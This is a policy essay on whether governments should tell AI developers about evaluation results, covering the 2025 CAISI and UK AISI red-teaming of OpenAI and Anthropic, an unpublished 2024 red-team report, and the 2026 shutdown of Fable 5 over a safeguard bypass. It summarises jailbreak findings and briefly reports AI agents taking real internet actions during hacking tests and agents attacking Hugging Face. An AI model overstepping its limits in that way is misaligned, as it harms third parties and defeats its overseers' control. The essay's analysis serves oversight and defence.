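The right date for sharing the results depends on the reason for the delay. To protect a test, it could be the day the agency retires the tasks. To preserve a lead over foreign rivals, eight months is a sensible upper limit, based on CAISI's estimate. In either case, the developer should get the results early enough to fix the model before releasing it. Suppose an agency finishes a test on March 1, the developer plans to release the model on April 15, and a repair would take three weeks. An eight-month delay would last until November 1, but the developer needs the results by March 25 to finish the repair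 before release. The agency should share them by then or ask the developer to postpone the release.

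## What developers lose by not knowing

A developer bases many decisions on what it believes its model can do, and it makes worse ones if a government withholds a result. The five most at risk are how to repair safeguards, whether the model has crossed the company's own danger threshold, how closely to guard the model's files, whether a test was right, and what to tell regulators. These decisions depend on different parts of a result, so sharing even one part can prevent some of the losses.

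### Repairing safeguards

A developer needs examples of a bypass to train a filter to stop it and to check that the fix works. It may not need many, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some methods can block a whole class of bypasses after a few examples.

Telling the company only that a bypass exists helps much less, because the company almost certainly assumed so already. Research by one of the pair found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. If a model has 100 bypasses that are equally hard to find, and the company finds and repairs 20 by itself, there is only a 20 percent chance that it has repaired the one the government knows about.

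A developer that receives only a vague warning about a bypass could respond by making all its filters stricter. Anthropic already sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a bypass that gets slightly past a filter still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Widening the margin gives some protection against unknown bypasses, but it also blocks more of honest users' ordinary programming work. A developer that knows the details of a bypass can close that gap without making the rest of the filter stricter.

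A developer can also lose evidence if the government delays telling it about a bypass. Once it knows of the bypass, it can search its records for anyone who has used it. Anthropic requires customer data for its model Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate bypasses, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If a government withheld news of a bypass for three months, the company might be able to search only the last month of records and never learn who had used the bypass in the first two.

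### Crossing the company's own threshold

Twelve AI companies have published policies for managing catastrophic risks, often called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a good framework as a set of if-then rules. If a measure of danger reaches a set level, the company's protections must reach a matching level. If the company can't provide those protections, it should pause development or release.

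A policy that requires safeguards above a certain test score won't take effect if the developer's score is too low. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes a simulated network attack in more than half of its attempts. Its own testers measure a 30 percent success rate, so it releases the model with the usual safeguards. If the NSA had measured 70 percent and said nothing, the company would have followed its policy in good faith and still released the model without the stronger safeguards the policy was meant to require.

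A cautious company could set its threshold well below the level it considers dangerous, as Stelling and colleagues recommend. But a 20-point safety margin wouldn't have been enough for GPT-4 Turbo, whose hacking score rose from 5 to 71 percent with better tools.

Companies may also have promised too little for a result to change what they do. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies had promised only that they "may consider" steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". An official could reasonably doubt that a company with such loose rules would act on a bad result. But the scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it has promised. Its managers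 also have a greater need for accurate information when they must decide without a firm rule.

### Guarding the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters and train away its refusals, and the company can't undo the theft.

Better security costs money and slows down a company's researchers, so how much to buy depends on how much harm the theft of its model would do. Suppose an upgrade costs $60 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5 percent to 2 percent. The upgrade is worth buying if a theft would do more than $2 billion of harm. A company that thinks its model is a mediocre hacker might put the harm at $1 billion and skip the upgrade. If the government knew the harm would be closer to $10 billion, it would know the upgrade was worth five times its price.

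A general judgment of how dangerous the model is would be enough for the company to make this decision, without the test tasks or the elicitation method. But the company needs that judgment early because, although engineers can sometimes add a filter in days, rebuilding a company's security may take many months.

An agency that hides a score from a developer to keep an advantage over foreign rivals may lose that advantage, because the developer will guard the model less well than it should and those rivals will have a better chance of stealing it.

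### Correcting a mistaken test

A developer can sometimes show that a government's result is wrong or less significant than it seems, because the developer knows how it trained the model, which version it gave the testers, and which safeguards it had switched off.

Testers' first conclusions can be wrong. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI at first thought the flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, and discovered only on further analysis that they weren't. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion and withheld its notes, OpenAI would have had no chance to catch the mistake.

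Testers may also know what a model did without knowing why. In 2026 UK AISI found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken actions on the real internet during hacking tests. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers weren't sure when an agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. UK AISI disclosed the incidents, and Anthropic began its own investigation. OpenAI pointed out that the tests used reduced safeguards and didn't reflect normal use of its models.

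A developer has an interest in making its model look safer, so the government should check any corrections the developer proposes to an evaluation result. But the developer can propose corrections only if the government shares enough of the result for it to respond to.

### Legal duties to assess and report risk

Several laws require developers to assess the dangers of their models and report those dangers to regulators. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

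A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and report on a model's risks before they put it on the market.

These duties depend on what the company knows. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can help someone attack power stations and tells nobody. The company runs its own tests, finds no such danger, and reports that to California, New York and the EU. All three are then falsely reassured. The company has probably not broken California's law, which makes an exception for reasonable statements in good faith. The regulators and the people who rely on them lose more than the company does.

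Deadlines for reporting incidents have the same weakness. If criminals are using a bypass that only the government knows about, the company hasn't discovered the incident, so its 15-day or 72-hour reporting period never begins.

If the government tells a company about a classified result, the company might then owe regulators an assessment that federal law forbids it to describe. But SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect national security, so the company could report a higher level of risk without giving the reason.

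The penalties are modest and hard to predict. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

Some companies may even prefer not to know what their models can do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that fear of lawsuits could deter developers from documenting their models' risks, because the record might help prove negligence. A government that withheld its results would protect such a company while leaving its users in danger.

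### The joint tests of 2025

The best evidence of what sharing results achieves comes from 2025, when CAISI and UK AISI tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic and told both companies what they found.

In July, CAISI's specialists attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had given them early access, so they already understood the system's design, and they used ChatGPT Agent to help look for flaws. They reported their attack to OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the two underlying flaws within one business day.

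UK AISI spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, the institute repeatedly attacked prototypes, which OpenAI strengthened between attacks. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers help that real attackers would not have had: it supplied model versions without some of their guardrails, showed the testers the reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

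UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change its products, change how it enforced its policies, or retrain its filters. By the end, the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger. A universal bypass now required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would trigger so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban their account.

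Both institutes also tested the filters that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the filters were vulnerable to hidden instructions, disguised requests and several universal bypasses. After one of these bypasses was found, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching one case. It could do this only because the testers showed it how the bypass worked. If they had said only that a universal bypass existed, Anthropic wouldn't have known which part of the design was at fault.

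| Testers | What they tested | What they found | What the company did | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ChatGPT Agent | Two flaws, with an attack that worked about half the time | Fixed both | One business day |
| UK AISI | OpenAI's biological safeguards | More than a dozen reported vulnerabilities | Changed products and enforcement, retrained filters | Not published |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Anthropic's filters | Several kinds of bypass, some universal | Patched some, redesigned the safeguards | Not published |

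These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to include. Both institutes endorsed them, in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. But the institutes did the testing, so they also have an interest in showing that their work is useful. Neither company says how many problems it left unfixed.

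It is also hard to know how many of the weaknesses the companies would have found without help. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard testing. UK AISI still found more than a dozen problems, which suggests it did more than repeat OpenAI's work.

### The unpublished report of 2024

An earlier government-backed exercise produced many more findings. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a program on assessing AI risks that NIST ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Wired reported in August 2025 that the researchers had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave and that the report had never been published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes Wired's reporting.

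*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in an online qualifying round, and that the organizers drew the testers in Arlington from the 30 highest scorers. Four companies had applied to have their systems attacked. Besides looking for weaknesses, the testers had to judge whether NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI was useful for this kind of work. The Decoder reported that some of the guide's categories proved too vague.

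The systems were Meta's language model Llama, a modeling platform from Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now owned by Cisco. Testers got some of them to give advice on cyberattacks, reveal personal data or explain how to join a terrorist group. The 139 weaknesses involved problems ranging from disinformation to unhealthy emotional attachment to a chatbot, so the total is a poor measure of how dangerous they were.

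In a 2025 post on a Williams College website, *unofficial publication*, a participant confirmed that the report had never appeared. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. None of the reported reasons involved protecting a test or a weapons secret.

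The four companies may not have lost much, because their representatives attended the exercise and could see at least some of the attacks. Other developers had no such chance, although their models may well have had similar weaknesses. Llama's weights are public, so businesses that had built products on it could have added their own filters if they had known what to block.

The 2025 tests led to publicly documented repairs, but there is no public record of what happened to the 139 findings. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the 2025 testers had months of access and regular meetings with engineers. But publishing a report, or sending it privately to other developers, would have cost very little compared with running the exercise.

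### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released on June 9 and, by the company's account, gave it no written evidence. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted organizations. Before the release, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, and Anthropic said none of them had found a universal bypass.

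Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on an unrelated call with White House officials. The officials encouraged him to report it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI*. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate the finding.

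| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 14 | Senior Anthropic engineers arrive in Washington |
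| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public |

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

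Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. The government didn't publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that officials probably relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export license. The department often does this for shipments of chip equipment to China, but it had never used the power so broadly.

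### Two accounts of the warning

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, gave a different account. He wrote on June 13 that a trusted partner of both sides had come forward with a bypass and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote (The Next Web, 2026). Sacks's account may be secondhand, since he presented it as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

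Other officials agreed with him. One told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call had included no details and the company had never refused to fix anything.

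Both sides could be describing the same conversations. Officials may have named a bypass and demanded action, while Anthropic thought the bypass was minor and wouldn't withdraw the model over it. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei argued on calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. An official who wanted the model taken down could easily have called that argument a refusal.

Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, which was before anyone reported the bypass. Officials had lost some trust in Anthropic after it gave about 50 more organizations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. These reports describe the NSA's view of access to the models but don't show what it thought of Amazon's finding.

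### How serious the bypass was

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had criticized the government's handling of software flaws, read Amazon's paper after Anthropic showed it to her. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote, according to Ma (2026). She said the paper showed abilities that people need to defend their systems, and she told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to its findings. TechSpot (2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, also reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

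Sacks thought that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon would almost certainly be serious. His argument depends on whether the bypass gave access to what made Mythos dangerous. The company and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence together.

Anthropic published the results on June 30. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic listed, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

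This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked. Anthropic said the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the company had a great deal to gain from this conclusion, and the government published no assessment of its own.

Anthropic repaired the weakness anyway. With the government's help, it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But the new filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more. When the filter stops a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. If Anthropic was right about how serious the weakness was, the repair gave honest programmers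 a worse product and added very little safety.

The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for bypasses. It would rate each one by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would presumably rate low on the first criterion. A government could use such a scale to tell a developer how worried it was without revealing how it reached that judgment.

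### What the missing evidence changed

Anthropic knew about the bypass, which Amazon had reported, and by the evening of June 12 it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. But it did not know the government's reasoning: which outputs worried officials, whether they had compared Fable 5 with other models, and what fix would satisfy them.

The government may have had no written reasoning to share. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, objects that officials relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. If nobody had carried out such an evaluation, officials acted without a result rather than withholding one from Anthropic. That is arguably worse, because to write an assessment, somebody would have had to check whether weaker models could do the same things.

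Written reasons probably wouldn't have ended the dispute on June 12, since Anthropic had already decided the problem was minor. But with them, the company could have started testing other models on the outputs that worried officials, and those tests later became its best evidence. It could also have started work on a repair officials would accept. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts that officials at first wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic built a filter for one technique. A clear request for that filter might have saved both sides several days.

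Much of the damage had other causes. Hundreds of millions of people lost access because the order covered all foreign nationals, and better evidence wouldn't have changed that. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of its models may have made both sides less willing to trust each other, although Sacks denied that it had anything to do with the order.

The government may have withheld something more important than its view of the bypass. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials didn't raise this in their conversations about the bypass. If both statements are true, the company lost a chance to search its own records for the intruders. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had acted quickly on an earlier warning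 of this kind, when officials asked it to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, commented on X that the episode might also make AI labs less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with officials, as Ma reported. Anthropic, however, promised the government earlier access to its models, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government testing. Its announcement mentions no promise by the government to give Anthropic its test results or its reasons for acting.

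### When a developer loses little

A developer loses least when it already has the same result. If its own testers and the NSA both find that a model succeeds at some attack in 70 percent of attempts, the company can strengthen its safeguards and inform regulators without seeing the NSA's figure. That figure could still help the company check its own test, but it probably wouldn't change the company's decisions.

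Waiting a few months to tell a developer about a bypass would also do little harm if the bypass only gives users help that weaker models provide without one. The developer would want to know about it eventually, perhaps to see whether it could lead to something worse.

Some developers might also ignore what they were told. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal bypass to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A company would probably take a government's report more seriously, and if it ignored the report, it could no longer say it hadn't known.

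Officials can't be sure that a developer already knows about a capability unless they ask. An agency could request the developer's test results before deciding whether to withhold its own. Asking about one capability might reveal what the agency had found, but the agency could avoid this by asking every developer the same questions about every model.

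## How secret decisions can be overseen

A company that objects to a government decision can usually ask officials to reconsider, complain to a legislator or sue. An AI developer can't do any of this when the government withholds an evaluation result, because it doesn't know about the decision.

American courts offer little help even to people who suspect that a secret decision affects them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared that the government was intercepting their calls had no standing to sue, because they couldn't show that it was doing so or soon would. A developer that suspected the NSA of withholding a safeguard bypass would have the same difficulty, and Executive Order 14409 gives it no enforceable right anyway.

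Somebody else therefore has to check the decision, and there are four main ways to do it:

- A vote among agencies with opposed interests takes place before the decision is final, so the agencies that would bear the harm can outvote the one that gains from secrecy.
- Reports to legislators come afterward, usually once a year. They show patterns, and legislators can respond by changing the law or cutting a budget.
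- An independent reviewer with full access reads the files on individual decisions and judges whether the agency followed its own rules.
- Publication after the event lets anyone judge a decision once the secret has lost most of its value.

### Checks on decisions about software flaws

Of the four checks, only the vote can stop a bad decision before it does harm. The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) has one, and departments that don't hack foreign networks, such as the Treasury, can vote. But the board votes only on software flaws that agencies bring to it, so other people have to look for the flaws that agencies don't submit.

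In December 2019, Congress gave itself a way to oversee these decisions through the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2020. The act required the director of national intelligence to explain which official at each intelligence agency decides whether a flaw goes to the board, and how. An agency that significantly changes that procedure must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days. The committees also receive useful classified counts each year.

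If the number of excluded flaws jumped from five to 50, the committees could see that agencies had started to avoid the board. But they couldn't tell from the count whether any particular decision was a mistake. To find out, a member would have to ask about individual flaws in a closed session, and would first need some reason to suspect a mistake.

The inspector general of the Intelligence Community has a legal right to direct access to the records of the programs the office oversees, and a high level of classification isn't by itself a valid reason to refuse. An inspector could read the NSA's file on a flaw and compare the date its analysts found it with the date the NSA submitted it. The director of national intelligence can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must give the congressional intelligence committees the reasons within seven days.

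An inspector general is better at catching broken rules than bad judgment. An inspector could show that the NSA submitted a flaw three weeks late, but would struggle to prove that the board was wrong to keep it secret, because the VEP charter has no formula for weighing intelligence value against public safety. Inspectors general also depend on the president to keep their jobs. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

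When agencies have disclosed secret decisions afterward, they have mostly disclosed ones that reflect well on them. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw in the way Windows checks digital signatures, which an attacker could have used to make a malicious program look trustworthy. The agency let Microsoft credit it by name. It has published no comparable account of a flaw that it used for years and then gave up, and the public knows about EternalBlue only because thieves released it. Published cases would be better evidence if the agency didn't choose them. An outsider could pick some at random, or the agency could release every case after a set number of years.

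### The British commissioner

Britain's investigatory powers commissioner is the best example of an independent reviewer. The commissioner's office, IPCO, reported that after its inspectors' first visits to GCHQ in 2019, they recommended changes to how GCHQ decides whether to disclose security flaws and listed subjects to investigate more closely the next year.

Recent reports contain much less about software flaws. IPCO published its report on 2024 in December 2025, and neither its list of principal issues nor the outline of its chapter on inspections has an entry for GCHQ's process. In earlier years the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, had written privately to the prime minister about matters too sensitive to publish, but he said he had no need to this time. The inspectors may have found nothing serious, or they may have spent little time on the process that year. Readers can't tell which,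 so even a good reviewer has to say what he checked in order to reassure the public.

The same report shows that the commissioner is willing to confront the agencies. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to let him see certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. He challenged the refusal and got the documents in September 2024. He also ruled that GCHQ and the security service MI5 had made an error by asking companies to hand over communications data voluntarily, and he called part of their legal argument "wholly unrealistic". But he accepted that the rule they had broken was hard to follow in practice, and the government later removed it.

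His office's budget for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before, although the office has taken on eight extra duties since 2017. It warned that more cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

An inspector who reads too few files may miss unjustified decisions. Suppose that 5 percent of an agency's decisions to keep secrets are unjustified. An inspector who reads 20 files chosen at random has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 60 files, the chance is 95 percent. Reading more files won't reveal findings that the agency never recorded. For those, a reviewer depends on insiders, and the commissioner accepts reports of serious concerns from current and former employees of the agencies he oversees.

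### The same checks applied to AI testing

Executive Order 14409 creates almost none of these checks for AI test results.

| Check | Software flaws in the US | Software flaws in Britain | AI results under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among agencies | Ten members, majority vote | Expert panel, then a board that includes other departments as needed | None in the public text |
| Reports to legislators | Yearly classified counts | Commissioner's annual report, which goes to Parliament | No specific duty |
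| Independent reviewer | Inspectors general, if they choose to look | The commissioner | Inspectors general, if they choose to look |
| Publication afterward | One year's count and a few chosen cases | General findings in some years | None |

The order requires the NSA's director to consult other officials before designating a covered model. Consultation is weaker than a vote because the director can ignore the advice, and the order doesn't require even consultation before the NSA withholds a result. It does give the Treasury secretary and the head of CISA, the government's civilian cyber defense agency, a role in building the tests. Both mainly want to keep American networks safe. If either could insist on telling a developer about a result, the NSA would have to persuade them both before withholding it.

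The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA's test overrated models that are good at explaining attacks but poor at carrying them out, the same people would apply the faulty test to every model, and no outside expert would see the scores. In the NSA's defense, it has rare expertise, and a secret is safer when fewer people know it. But a company can at least dispute its designation, so the objection is even stronger when results are withheld and the company never learns there is a finding to dispute.

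Congress has a general power to find out about secret decisions. The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. But the NSA might argue that testing an American company's product isn't an intelligence activity, and a committee would still need to know what to ask.

Five Democratic senators asked some of the right questions in a letter dated August 3, 2026. They asked which officials evaluate a model's risk, whether independent experts could help design the tests, and how the government distinguishes an isolated safeguard bypass from an unacceptable danger. They also asked whether a company facing restrictions would be notified, could offer technical evidence, and could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

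The letter mainly responded to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it concentrates on government action against a model. None of its nine questions covers a dangerous finding that the government keeps secret and does not act on. The company then has nothing to appeal, although its users may be in more danger.

AI companies have shown that they can publish detailed reports soon after a serious incident. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) recounts that by late August 2026, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. They had read about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 700 AI agents took part in the attack. A government would have more to hide than OpenAI did, but it could follow the same practice once a developer has repaired a bypass.

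### The dispute over the framework

The administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models might contain some of the missing checks. On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the abuse of executive power, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of participating companies and the program's legal authority. It sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group said it wanted only the procedure, not the classified tests or thresholds. It also argued that the information would soon be out of date, because officials apply the rules again each time a company releases a major model. Protect Democracy (2026) gave the court a draft order that would have required the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and hand over whatever they could by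 September 30.

In the middle of the month, the White House science office sent 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus posted screenshots and wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the pages revealed almost nothing except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

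On September 15 the two sides told the court that the group had narrowed its request to four categories. The group wanted the framework's text, the terms on which companies join the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws, documents naming the "trusted partners" with early access to models, and the legal authority for both programs. The Information described this as an agreement.

In its answer, dated October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, and said it couldn't separate out any passage for release. For the legal authority, it pointed only to a draft executive order from May 24. It listed no record that set out Gold Eagle's terms. Bot Mutiny, which described the letter on November 6, found no court ruling on the government's reasons. A judge who doubted those reasons could read the seven-page framework privately and decide whether to release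 any of it.

Protect Democracy learned more even from this refusal than a developer would learn about a withheld test result. In these lawsuits, courts generally expect the government to list each record it withholds and explain why, so the public now knows the framework's title, date and length. A developer gets no such list, and if it requested the NSA's results on its model, the agency would probably refuse to confirm or deny that it had any.

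Twenty-eight advocacy groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump on September 9 to publish the secret framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked officials in October how much the industry had influenced it.

The new Congress could go further. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In its analysis of the midterms, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A committee could demand the seven pages, and members with access to classified information could ask how many results the NSA has kept from developers. No committee has publicly announced plans to ask for that number.

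Congress can also bargain over renewing the legal protections that Gold Eagle relies on. A 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and Congress has been renewing those protections for short periods. Protect Democracy argued that members should see how the program works before renewing the protections again. Congress could make the framework's release a condition of renewal.

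### The government's case for secrecy

The administration has given four main legal grounds, of varying strength, for withholding the records. It says that disclosure could gravely damage national security. It also cites the 2015 law on sharing cyber information, the confidentiality of business records, and the privacy of advice given to the president and within government.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the list of trusted partners. A foreign spy who knew which power company had early access to an unreleased model would know which company to steal from. The government also drew the names from customer lists that AI companies supplied in confidence, and companies might stop supplying such lists if officials published them.

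The need for private advice is a good reason to withhold drafts. It's a weaker reason to withhold a finished policy, because American courts have long distinguished between the discussion that leads to a rule and the rule an agency applies. The White House can claim wider protection for communications with the president, so it might still be able to withhold a finished policy.

National security could justify hiding some of the seven pages, because they might describe the secure rooms where testers run the models or hint at the threshold. But officials have already briefed companies on the framework, and one official described it as unclassified. Disclosing which office a developer should call, or how many days officials have to answer, seems unlikely to help an enemy.

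The VEP is the best evidence that a government can publish a process and still protect what goes through it. Its charter, public since 2017, lists which agencies vote, what they consider and how long they have. The flaws themselves have stayed secret, and nobody has shown that the charter helped an attacker find one. Britain published an outline of its own process in 2018. The 28 groups proposed the same split between a public process and secret contents for AI, and accepted that some parts of the framework might also have to remain confidential.

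Published counts could reveal more about AI models than they do about software flaws under the VEP. The government finds flaws in thousands of programs, so a count reveals nothing about any one of them, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models. If the NSA tested four models in a quarter and reported that it had withheld one bypass, each developer would know there was a one in four chance that the bypass was in its own model. A developer might then find the bypass, which would be good for the public but would end the secret. The NSA could avoid this by publishing yearly totals or ranges and giving exact figures only to the committees. The risk comes from publishing counts, so it doesn't justify hiding the rules.

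Secrecy also makes favoritism easier. Allen notes that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and says the public shouldn't trust it blindly. If officials can share results "as appropriate", they could warn a company they like and leave its rival to learn of the same weakness from criminals. No public evidence shows that they have done this. A single developer couldn't check, but a reviewer could by comparing what officials told each developer about similar findings.

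The framework may affect whether a second government can discover what the first one withholds. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer might lose access to pre-release testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, which might by chance reveal a weakness that the NSA was keeping secret.

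### A written default and an expiry date

The simplest reform would be a written rule that an agency must tell the developer what it found unless officials decide otherwise. Such a rule would have a large effect because busy officials leave many questions undecided. Suppose the NSA makes 100 findings and officials have time to consider only 20, of which they disclose ten and withhold ten. With the same decisions, developers would hear about ten findings if the default is silence and 90 if it is disclosure.

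The rule would need a deadline that leaves the developer time to make repairs before release, and exceptions for test tasks and nuclear weapons secrets. President Trump could add it to the executive order without Congress, but a later president could remove it just as easily, as happened to the duty in Memorandum 25. A law would last longer, but Trump would have to sign it. Congress required reports on software flaws through the yearly defense bill, which presidents usually sign, and could require a report on withheld AI results the same way.

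Someone also has to enforce the rule. For years, the VEP has had a default in favor of disclosure, but outsiders still can't tell how often agencies follow it.

An expiry date would deal with decisions that officials make once and forget. The government already sets such dates when it classifies documents, normally ten years or less, but AI models become obsolete much faster. Under a stricter version, permission to withhold a result would lapse after 60 days unless the agencies voted to renew it.

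Shorter periods mean more reviews. If the government were withholding 50 findings, a yearly review would put about four cases before each monthly meeting. A 60-day limit would raise that to about 25, because each finding would come up six times a year. Some of that burden is useful, since an agency won't keep defending a secret of little value, but officials with so many cases might simply approve them all. A sensible compromise is 60 days for bypasses, which other people may discover quickly, and a longer period for elicitation methods. Permission to withhold a finding should also end when the developer is about to release the model, unless the agencies vote again.

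### A member who argues for disclosure

When the agencies meet, the NSA can describe exactly what it would lose by telling a developer, but the developer isn't there to explain what it could repair. One member could have the job of making the developer's case.

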